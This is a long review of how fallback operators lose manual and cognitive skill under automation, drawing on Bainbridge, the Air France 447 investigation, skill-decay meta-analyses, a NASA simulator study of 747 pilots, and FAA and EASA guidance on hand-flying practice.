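# Keeping operators able to take over: recurrent manual practice and adaptive allocation of control

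## The human fallback and how it weakens

Many automated systems keep a person in reserve. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of its route while the pilots watch. Computers hold a chemical plant at its set points while operators sit at the panels. A partly automated car steers itself along the motorway but relies on the driver to take the wheel when it can't. The *fallback operator* is the person a system's safety argument relies on to act when the automation fails or reaches its limits. A *takeover* happens when that person takes on a task because the automation can no longer do it.

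Taking over from automation is a skill, and automation removes most of the chances to practise it. Employers, regulators and designers have tried to compensate with regular manual practice, with planned periods during operation when the operator takes back control, and with systems that shift work between person and machine according to how the person is coping. Aviation has the longest record of dealing with this problem, but nuclear power, process control, driving, medicine and software engineering have all faced versions of it.

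Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 after its pilots failed to take over successfully from the autopilot. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation report, describes the accident using data from the flight recorders. The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, with the captain on his rest break, when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the external tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot who took the controls made nose-up inputs, and in less than a minute the aeroplane had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly normally. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.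 The airspeed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds. Neither copilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and their simulator exercise on lost airspeed was set shortly after take-off. BEA also lists other causes, including the startle of the disconnection, a cockpit display that gave no clear sign of the airspeed fault, and guidance bars that disappeared and reappeared. The accident is therefore not a clear case of faded skill, since the trouble with hand-flying in cruise seems to have come more from a lack of training than from skill decay.

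### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) had described the general mechanism a quarter of a century earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mostly on the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates everything that he or she can specify. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could think how to automate. In practice, these amount to checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

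An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. The difference lies largely in gain and timing (how big a correction to make, and when), which are the parts of the skill that suffer most from disuse. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one. Such an operator has to act, wait for the effect and act again. If the plant responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell a fault in the process from a misjudged correction, and each further correction adds to the workload. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is least likely to have them at that time.

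Knowledge also fades without use, because people more easily retrieve what they use often. Operators come to understand how a plant behaves by applying their ideas and seeing whether they work, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge observed that the people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run those plants by hand. She wrote that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

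Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators the rare, hard cases, but the routine work was what had trained them for those cases. Where alarms come all day, ordinary work still gives them plenty of practice. The problem grows as the automation improves. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Operators may feel the loss of practice themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

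This is an argument, with supporting citations, and it gives the direction of the effect but not its size, such as how much ability an operator loses in a month. A reappraisal three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and describe the same chain, in which people come to rely on the system, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then struggle to react when the technology fails. They propose that the same happens in office work, but leave this for others to test, since most of the literature they drew on concerns the control of complex technical systems.

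### Three losses

Bainbridge's account runs together several kinds of decline that are worth pulling apart, because they proceed at very different speeds.

Hand skill is the ability to control the system physically, such as holding an aircraft's pitch, bringing a valve to the right setting, or steering a car out of a skid. *Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of use. The *retention interval* is the time between the last practice of a skill and when someone tests or needs it. Each skill has its own retention interval, so an operator can work many hours and still go a long time without practicing a particular skill. The copilot who was flying Air France 447 had logged 61 hours in the previous thirty days, including one landing and two take-offs.

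Cognitive skill covers navigating, diagnosing and deciding. The crew of flight 447 noticed and said aloud that they had lost their airspeed indications, but never connected this with the procedure written for it. In medicine and software, the task is often almost entirely cognitive, as when a doctor looks for a lesion on a screen or an engineer looks for a flaw in code. Manual and cognitive skill are not always easy to separate. Bainbridge's operator, for example, needs both to work out whether the plant or the last correction is at fault. Both kinds of skill fade over weeks to years, though not necessarily at the same rate.

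Operators can also lose *vigilance*, the sustained attention that lets a monitor notice rare signals such as an automation failure, within minutes. Bainbridge, citing laboratory work from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is past controlling. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, argues that a fully automated task stays in the operator's workload as an obligatory monitoring task, which people do rather badly.

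Operators who lose vigilance also lose situation awareness, their running picture of what the system is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has not had that time, and must either decide on minimal information or spend time gathering more.

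A pilot who has just trained in a simulator can still miss a warning, and an alert operator who fully understands the plant's current state may no longer have the manual skill to stabilise it. Gan and Gan (2026) make a similar distinction in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an economic model of how organisations maintain people's ability to check automated work. They distinguish experts who have not followed the current situation from reviewers whose competence has deteriorated. They also identify a separate problem, automation bias, in which a reviewer simply defers to the machine. The research they cite found that training and instructions had not prevented this bias.

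To see any of these losses, one has to look at *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does the task with the automation or AI assistance switched off. Good results with the aid running reveal little about it. For tasks of detection there is a further trap, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every fault. Researchers therefore often use the *sensitivity index*, written d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones:

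d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of faulty cases that the person flags. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases flagged by mistake. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the person is guessing. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation that has just lost its automated checker catches 21.5 percent of errors if it tolerates a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 50.6 percent if it tolerates 20 percent. d′ is about 0.86 in both cases, so the reviewers who catch more errors are no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

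### Three measures against them

*Recurrent practice* means performing the task by hand at intervals, in a simulator or in service, to counter the slow loss of manual and cognitive skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that seemed laughable, simulator practice instead. She thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions required a high-fidelity one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to include general strategies as well as set responses. BEA added that trainees more or less know which failures are coming, so the exercise leaves out the startle of a real one.

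A *hand-back* is a planned, temporary return of an automated task to the person while the automation still works. It is mainly meant to counter the fast loss. Someone who has just been steering has been attending to the road and has a recent picture of it. Ten minutes of hand-flying on an ordinary flight can serve as both a hand-back and recurrent practice, but the first purpose needs a test later in the same flight and the second needs one weeks or months afterwards. Hancock, who calls hand-backs automation "cycling", warns of drawbacks whenever a person assumes, relinquishes or resumes manual control, and thinks these make cycling problematic as a long-term strategy unless designers can make the transitions smooth.

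Under *adaptive allocation*, the system changes who does a task, or how much it helps, according to events, performance or the operator's state. The *trigger* is the measured condition that prompts the change. In an early scheme from 1979 that Bainbridge describes, the trigger was the number of tasks waiting. The computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting and an autopilot had control. Adaptive allocation is meant to manage attention and workload in the moment. It can relieve an operator who has too much to do, or return work to one who has too little. Any skill it preserves over months is a by-product of the manual work it leaves to the operator.

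Under *adaptable allocation*, the operator decides when a task passes between person and machine. Leaving the decision to either the operator or the system has drawbacks. Writing about displays that change to suit the operator, Bainbridge noted that having to ask for a change adds work for someone already under time pressure, but that nobody knew how confusing the changes would be if the operator did not control them. The same concerns apply to allocating tasks. Drawing on the early research, she also stressed that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the operator and computer have the same problems as a human team in which nobody is clear who is responsible for what.

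### What a safety claim assumes

A *safety claim* is a statement, backed by evidence, that a design or operation meets a certain level of safety. When the claim relies on a person taking over, some of the evidence has to be about that person.

Suppose, for illustration, that the automation drops out once in 10,000 hours and the fallback operator fails in one takeover out of 100. This produces one accident per million hours. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable and operators fail no more often per takeover, the rate falls to one accident per ten million hours. But if the operators, who now take over a tenth as often, come to fail one time in ten, the rate returns to one per million.

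The operator's failure rate in this sum is also hard to know. Examiners measure it on a scheduled date, often soon after training, when the candidate expects something to go wrong. A real takeover comes at an unpredictable time, after an unplanned retention interval, perhaps forty minutes into a quiet watch. The operator's failure is also not independent of the machine's, since the conditions that cause the automation to fail may well cause the person to fail too. BEA stressed this point, arguing that aviation's safety model always assumes a crew can control the flight path at first and then diagnose the fault quickly enough to find the right procedure. A crew that loses its grasp of the situation loses both abilities together, and the model is then in what BEA called "common failure mode".

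This assumption had gone largely unexamined. In earlier incidents, crews had repeatedly not applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, yet the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had considered the risk mitigated, partly because the procedure existed. BEA also pointed out that certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill who have followed an appropriate training programme, but there was no defined method for checking that a programme was appropriate. Gan and Gan raise the same objection to plans for manual checks of AI-assisted work, because including reviewers in a process diagram does not show that they can still recognise the errors.

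For some failures, a claim should not rely on human takeover. Bainbridge held that when a fault develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, whatever the investment needed. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

French courts are still deciding who is responsible when a takeover fails. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). Part of the case against Air France was that it had not trained crews for Pitot probe icing (AP, *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus,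 Air France guilty*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

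## Which unused skills decay, and how fast

How often a fallback operator needs to practise depends on how fast the skill fades, which varies widely between skills. Psychologists have studied skill decay since the early 1900s, mostly by teaching people a task and retesting them after a period without practice. Airline pilots are harder to study this way because they keep flying while some of their skills go unused.

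### The retention curve

In a typical retention experiment, researchers train people on a task until they reach some standard, test them, keep them away from the task for a set time and then test them again. The retention curve shows how the loss grows with the retention interval. Reviewers who want to put typing and flying on the same curve convert each result into an effect size, d:

d = (M₂ − M₁) / SD

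M₁ is the average score at the end of training, M₂ is the average after the gap, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people. A negative d means people got worse. At d = −1, someone with an average score after training would score at about the 16th percentile of the original scores after the gap. Because d compares the loss with the spread between people, not with what the job requires, a group of experts with similar scores could have a large negative d and all still be good enough.

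The loss also depends on how well people learned the skill. *Overlearning* is practice that continues after the trainee can already do the task correctly. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites earlier reviewers who considered it the most important influence on retention. A test at the end of training can easily fail to detect overlearning because accuracy soon reaches its maximum. Two trainees who each complete a faultless run get the same mark, even if one has practised twice as long. The paper also cites a 1979 study by Bahrick in which everyone was equally proficient straight after training, but people with previous training retained more in the long term. Bahrick concluded that end-of-training scores were not enough to predict long-term retention.

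People relearn much faster than they learn. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, recounts an early case in which the experimenter, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained himself in 11 days. Fast relearning helps operators who get a refresher course before returning to work, but it helps little in a takeover, where the first attempt counts. Retention tests that average over several attempts include some relearning, so they make the skill look better preserved than it would be in an emergency.

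### How much people lose

After removing 11 outliers, Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results covering 8,719 participants. Most of the results came from laboratory studies. Tatel later repeated the analysis on studies published up to 1998, but kept only skills with a substantial physical component and separated accuracy measures from speed measures. The table gives the average d for each retention interval, with the number of results in brackets.

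| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks | Tatel, motor skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
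| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that the loss grows with the length of the gap, and across their eight intervals the correlation is −0.51. But the increase is not steady. The measured loss is smaller in the third month than in the second week, probably because each interval covers different tasks and different people. They had hoped to fit a curve to the data but gave up because the intervals and effects were too unevenly distributed.

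Their abstract gives a d of −1.4 for gaps of over a year, but their own table gives −1.27, which comes from three results. They also write that people were then performing at less than 92 percent of their earlier level, which looks like a slip. A d of −1.4 means that the average person after the gap scored lower than about 92 percent of the group had after training, which is a far heavier loss than an 8 percent drop in performance.

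Tatel's column shows that a trainer who tested motor skills only in the first week would have no warning of how much accuracy people lose later. People had lost almost none of their accuracy within a week, but about two and a half standard deviations after more than a year. The second figure comes from only seven results, and the two figures come from different people.

In the pooled results of Arthur and colleagues, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. The average loss was −1.15 for tasks that mainly involve mental operations, problem solving and decisions, and −0.75 for those that mainly involve strength or coordination. Some of that gap may come from how researchers scored the tasks. People lost much less on tasks scored for speed (−0.32) than on those scored for accuracy (−1.00), and speed scores made up 19 of the 69 physical results but only 14 of the 109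 cognitive ones. On a rough calculation, this imbalance would account for about a quarter of the gap. The averages combine all retention intervals, so they do not show whether the gap widens with time.

The loss also depended on the test setting, averaging −0.94 when people returned to the same place and procedure and −2.07 when something about the test had changed. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is still a concern for anyone who relies on simulator checks, because a check usually resembles the training more closely than a real failure does.

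Tatel's main analysis is much larger, with 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources published up to October 2022, and it treats time as a continuous quantity. For accuracy the fitted line is roughly

d = −0.25 − 0.08 × (months without regular use)

which gives a loss of about 0.7 standard deviations after six months and 1.2 after a year. The slope for speed is shallower, at 0.06 per month. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article with the same design and nearly the same data, expresses the loss as a share of what people had gained in training. Half of the gain in accuracy was gone after about 6.5 months, and half of the gain in speed after about 13.

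These numbers are a weak basis for a practice schedule, because the retention interval explained only about 14 percent of the variation between results for accuracy and 5 percent for speed. Only 14 of the 493 retention intervals exceeded a year. Accuracy also declined about 0.11 standard deviations per month faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis of 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces, gives a smaller average loss of −0.38 and reports no clear linear relationship with the length of nonuse. Most of this research also followed people who had only recently learned the task, unlike a pilot with 15,000 flight hours.

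### Pilots who stopped flying

In the classic experiment on lapsed pilots, published in full in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped all their flying for four months and tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, provided they had learned it well to begin with. But they had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks, including recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

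According to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), a 1976 review by Prophet reported that pilots retained much of their motor skill even after six months without practice, while their cognitive skills faded faster.

Childs and Spears, like several other authors, separated continuous tasks, such as holding a course, from fixed sequences, such as a preflight check. Their 1986 review concluded that people retain continuous tasks better. Arthur and colleagues expected to confirm this but found the reverse, with a loss of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for fixed sequences. However, their continuous category included problem solving, and 85 of its 120 results came from cognitive tasks. They suspected that this mixture caused the reversal. If so, the result is only weak evidence against the older view that pilots forget a checklist sooner than how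 to hold a heading.

### Pilots who kept flying with the automation on

Airline pilots who use the autopilot may still hand-fly part of a trip, and they are supposed to follow what the automation is doing throughout. Casner and colleagues studied whether this is enough to preserve the pilots' skills. They tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, in a full-motion-class simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. Each did all the flying, while a second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

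The first part of the test compared levels of automation along a route already stored in the flight management computer. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another the pilots steered by hand with automatic thrust and a *flight director*, a display that shows which control inputs to make. In the "raw data" condition they steered and set the thrust themselves using the basic instruments. They flew an arrival, an approach, and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing), but used the autopilot only on the arrival. The table shows how many assignments they missed.

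| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed off by more than 10 knots | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude off by more than 300 feet | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: off the runway's centre-line beam | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: off the descent beam | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
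| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: off course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Neither the level of automation nor recent practice had a significant effect on the arrival or the approach. Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' scanning and hand control "reasonably well-retained", with some rustiness. The exception was the missed approach, a busy phase in which pilots flying on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. The paper's text attributes the higher error rate to the flight-director condition, but its table and its later call for more raw-data practice both suggest otherwise. Error counts also understate some of the trouble, because pilots made fewer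 speed errors on the raw-data arrival than with the flight director, but those errors averaged 42 knots rather than 15.

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used VOR stations, radio beacons that the crew must select one after another as the flight proceeds. All 16 had trained extensively on this equipment, and none still practised with it. Only one had trouble tuning a station and only one had trouble flying to it. The errors came later:

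| Navigation task without the computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Respecting the minimum descent altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud. They knew how to work the radios and could still hold a speed, but they often failed to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

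Finally, Casner and colleagues switched off the system that alerts crews to faulty instruments and introduced three faults. When the pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. Twelve strayed from their altitude, including all five who did not check. When the heading indicator was skewed, 15 remarked on the problem, 10 cross-checked and nine found the cause. The last fault blocked the probes that supply every airspeed display, much like the fault that preceded the loss of flight 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, while the others had four to thirteen.

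About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 percent when hand-flying with the flight director and 7 percent when hand-flying on raw data. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but did no worse at hand control. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation gradually lose the skills it has taken over. That may be right, but they measured wandering and errors in the same sessions, so inattention that day could explain the correlations without any skill decay.

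The larger problem is that nobody tested these pilots before they spent years with the automation, and there was no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. The study measures unaided performance at one point in time, so its conclusions about retention depend on the assumption that the pilots had once done better. Navigating by beacon may also just be harder than holding an altitude. The sample is small too. One error in 16 attempts is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 30 percent. The 1971 experiment strengthens the case for a real decline in cognitive skill, because it compared pilots before and after a gap and found the same split.

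### Reported skill and measured skill

Pilots' accounts of their own practice were a poor guide to their performance. Seven of the 16 said that their recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument indications, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. A modest benefit could go undetected in groups this small. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that this prepares crews for little beyond those failures.

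The evidence from medicine includes both opinions and measurements of skill loss, which are easy to confuse. Tatel cites surgical trainees who felt less proficient after a period in research, and military physicians who returned from deployment with little confidence in procedures they had rarely performed there. These reports are opinions, though they may be well founded. Tatel also cites measured results from a group of medical students, only 5 percent of whom could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

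The same distinction applies to the airline groundings of 2020 and 2021, which interrupted crews' practice around the world, as Mengelkoch and his co-authors had done on purpose. To measure how much skill its pilots lost, an airline would need simulator scores from before and after the groundings, graded in the same way, with the later scores taken before any refresher training. A survey of how rusty pilots felt on their return would measure their confidence instead.

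Some decay figures in circulation were never measured. Leonidov models skill as falling exponentially with time. One of his inputs is a decline of about 30 percent in cognitive skills over four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. They report no such figure and could not have found one, since they tested each pilot only once. Under his formula, that rate of loss would bring a pilot down to the 80 percent minimum he sets after about two and a half months. No experiment on these pilots supports basing a training schedule on that interval.

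### What practice has to cover

Hand-flying with the flight director on is the easiest practice to arrange, but it exercises the skill that needs practice least. Of the 16 pilots, 11 said they did it at least sometimes. Casner and colleagues thought it probably wasn't enough even to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp, because the flight director shows the pilot what to do. Only two of the pilots ever practised hand-flying with the flight director off.

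The evidence suggests that the skills that fade fastest are the mental ones automation has taken over: keeping track of position without a map display, knowing which step comes next, cross-checking a doubtful instrument and finding the cause of a fault that no alarm has identified. Raw-data flying also seems to fade, especially in busy phases such as the missed approach. Casner and colleagues suggest practicing the cognitive tasks in flight, in recurrent training or on simple computer-based simulators, so these skills may be among the cheaper ones to rehearse. The practice faults have to vary, or crews will learn to handle only the familiar ones.

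Even occasional use seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations per month, among people who had some chance to perform the task during the gap. Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubted that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

All of this assumes that the operator once mastered the skill. The 16 pilots had all trained extensively on raw data at the start of their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand control may not hold if airlines give new pilots less of this training.

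## Rules that require or encourage manual practice

Regulators have had to set policy on manual practice without reliable estimates of how quickly manual skills decline without it. Aviation authorities mostly recommend hand-flying and let each airline decide how much. Aviation and nuclear power also have binding rules, but several of these measure activity, such as landings or hours on shift, that only partly reflects manual skill.

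### The FAA's advice, 2013 to 2022

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to build hand-flying into both training and *line operations*, the ordinary flights that carry passengers or cargo. The recommendation appeared in *Manual Flight Operations*, Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 13002. The FAA uses SAFOs to send airlines safety information and recommendations. An analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA thought continuous use of the autopilot and automatic thrust could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly from an undesired state.

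The FAA gave low workload and flight outside RVSM airspace as examples of suitable conditions for manual flying. RVSM (reduced vertical separation minimum) allows aircraft above 29,000 feet to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and airlines have to use the autopilot there to keep that separation. Crews therefore can't practice manual flying at cruising altitude in service, and can realistically rehearse a failure like the one on Air France 447 only in a simulator. The FAA also noted that some pilots on long flights with extra crew may get little practice.

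The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (SAFO 17007, 2017) is more specific. The FAA based it on *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2016 recommendation from ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training. The FAA recommends that airlines teach and assess hand-flying in every course and encourage it in line operations when conditions permit. It also recommends that pilots hand-fly the whole departure and the whole arrival at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight where that is practicable and allowed. The FAA left out the committee's advice that practice should cover more than the first and last thousand feet, which would have given airlines a clearer minimum.

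The captain decides whether to hand-fly on a given day, and is supposed to weigh the weather and terrain, the time of day, the crew's physical and mental state, traffic, faults on the aircraft, the demands of air traffic control and the crew's experience. Almost any of these can be a reason to leave the autopilot on. Including experience is awkward, because a cautious captain could treat a new copilot's inexperience as a reason not to let them practise.

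The FAA advised airlines against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence". ACT ARC had explained that its working group knew of no evidence for a specific target, and wanted to revisit the question if any appeared.

Ten hours a month would in any case be far more hand-flying than many crews could manage. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the aviation safety group for the Americas, cites flight data from three large airlines, where hand-flying averaged less than five minutes per flight. At that rate, a pilot would need more than 120 flights a month to reach ten hours, even if that pilot did all the hand-flying.

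Advisory Circular 120-123, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats most of the 2017 advice in broader guidance that also covers monitoring, automation and control of the aircraft's speed and height. The FAA warns that policies requiring too much automation may make it harder for pilots to retain manual skills. It advises airlines to plan how pilots regain proficiency after short and long absences, and to give pilots on enlarged long-haul crews consistent time at the controls. The FAA also adopted the committee's proposal for a formal risk assessment, which the 2017 alert had omitted. It now wants "validated" scientific evidence before an airline sets a quota.

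The FAA is more demanding about tests in the circular. It points out that many hand-flown exercises, such as an approach on one engine, are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's skill at anything else. It suggests mixing expected and unexpected tasks. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. An examiner who watches only the final approach, with the aircraft already set up for landing, learns little about whether the pilot can plan a descent, manage speed and deal with controllers at the same time. In an exercise where the trim runs away (a fault in the system that balances the aircraft's controls), the pilot should diagnose the problem, run the checklists and continue to a landing rather than stop once the aircraft is stable. Planning and diagnosis were also the weak points of the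 pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

The FAA also recommends training pilots to take over control, including in expected and unexpected takeovers from automated systems. It holds that pilots must be able to hand-fly the aircraft at any time, even for an entire flight. This is a strong assumption, because pilots may get less than five minutes of practice on each trip.

Some of that practice may also be relatively easy. The FAA's definition counts pilots as flying manually if they steer with the flight director on or set only the thrust by hand. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots try several combinations of aids, including one with all of them off, but an airline could promote only the easiest combination and still follow much of the guidance.

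All three documents are advice. An airline that receives a SAFO may find another action just as effective, and the contents of the circular "do not have the force and effect of law". The FAA still listed the circular as active in January 2026.

### European advice and the paper to ICAO

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (SIB 2013-05), in April 2013. It describes airline policies in Europe that ranged from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA encouraged hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", in line operations, and listed factors much like those the FAA later adopted. Airlines were to write the conditions for hand-flying into their manuals and agree them with the national authority.

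Unlike the FAA in its first alert, EASA recommended *flight data monitoring*, the routine analysis of recorded flights, to see whether hand-flying made deviations from normal precision larger or more frequent. Airlines could then adjust their policies based on the results.

In September 2022 the United States described its draft circular to the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The U.S. information paper, *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), invited the Assembly to review the draft "for consideration and awareness" and proposed no international standard. The paper covers the same subjects as the circular, including the advice that pilots should learn to identify suitable occasions for hand-flying and use them. It describes manual skills as necessary "in many situations", which the FAA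 strengthened to "in all situations" when it published the circular two months later.

EASA revised its bulletin in June 2025. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) refers airlines to the American circular for detailed guidance but is more cautious about hand-flying on commercial flights. The FAA suggests that extensive hand-flying may be possible on normal flights, whereas EASA wants a careful assessment of the conditions under which crews may practise. EASA dropped its earlier instruction to agree these conditions with the national authority. It repeated, almost word for word, its description from twelve years earlier of how much airline policies vary, but cited no new survey of the airlines. It also decided that the problem did not warrant a Safety Directive, which would have been binding, so the bulletin is still only a recommendation.

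### Did airlines follow the advice?

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) is an audit, requested by members of Congress, of how the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation and manual flying. The auditors picked nine airlines at random from 81 and interviewed managers, pilots and the FAA staff who oversaw them.

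Auditors found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but acknowledged that no industry-wide analysis had validated the figure. Only two of the nine airlines in the audit had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot. The FAA had therefore encouraged more hand-flying in 2013 without knowing how much pilots already did, and by the time of the audit it still did not know whether the amount had changed.

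Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in a "low-threat" environment. The auditors noted that this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's recommendation, but senior managers at the airline told them that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such an environment. An airline could therefore nominally follow the alert while its pilots got almost no hand-flying practice.

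Practice in the simulator did not clearly make up for this. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. The FAA required proficiency in takeoffs, landings and abnormal events, but allowed varying levels of automation. One pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error. This is one examiner's impression, but it is plausible because the candidates are being graded.

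The auditors also expected pilots to have fewer opportunities to fly manually in service. The FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that rely on advanced automation, and seven of the ten busiest US airports had significantly increased their use of satellite-based arrival routes between 2010 and 2013.

The Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed, and said its 2013 pilot-training rule already met the recommendation by adding manual exercises. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra exercises were enough. They also asked for metrics of how well pilots monitor the aircraft. The FAA rejected metrics as a basis for training and offered guidance on monitoring duties instead.

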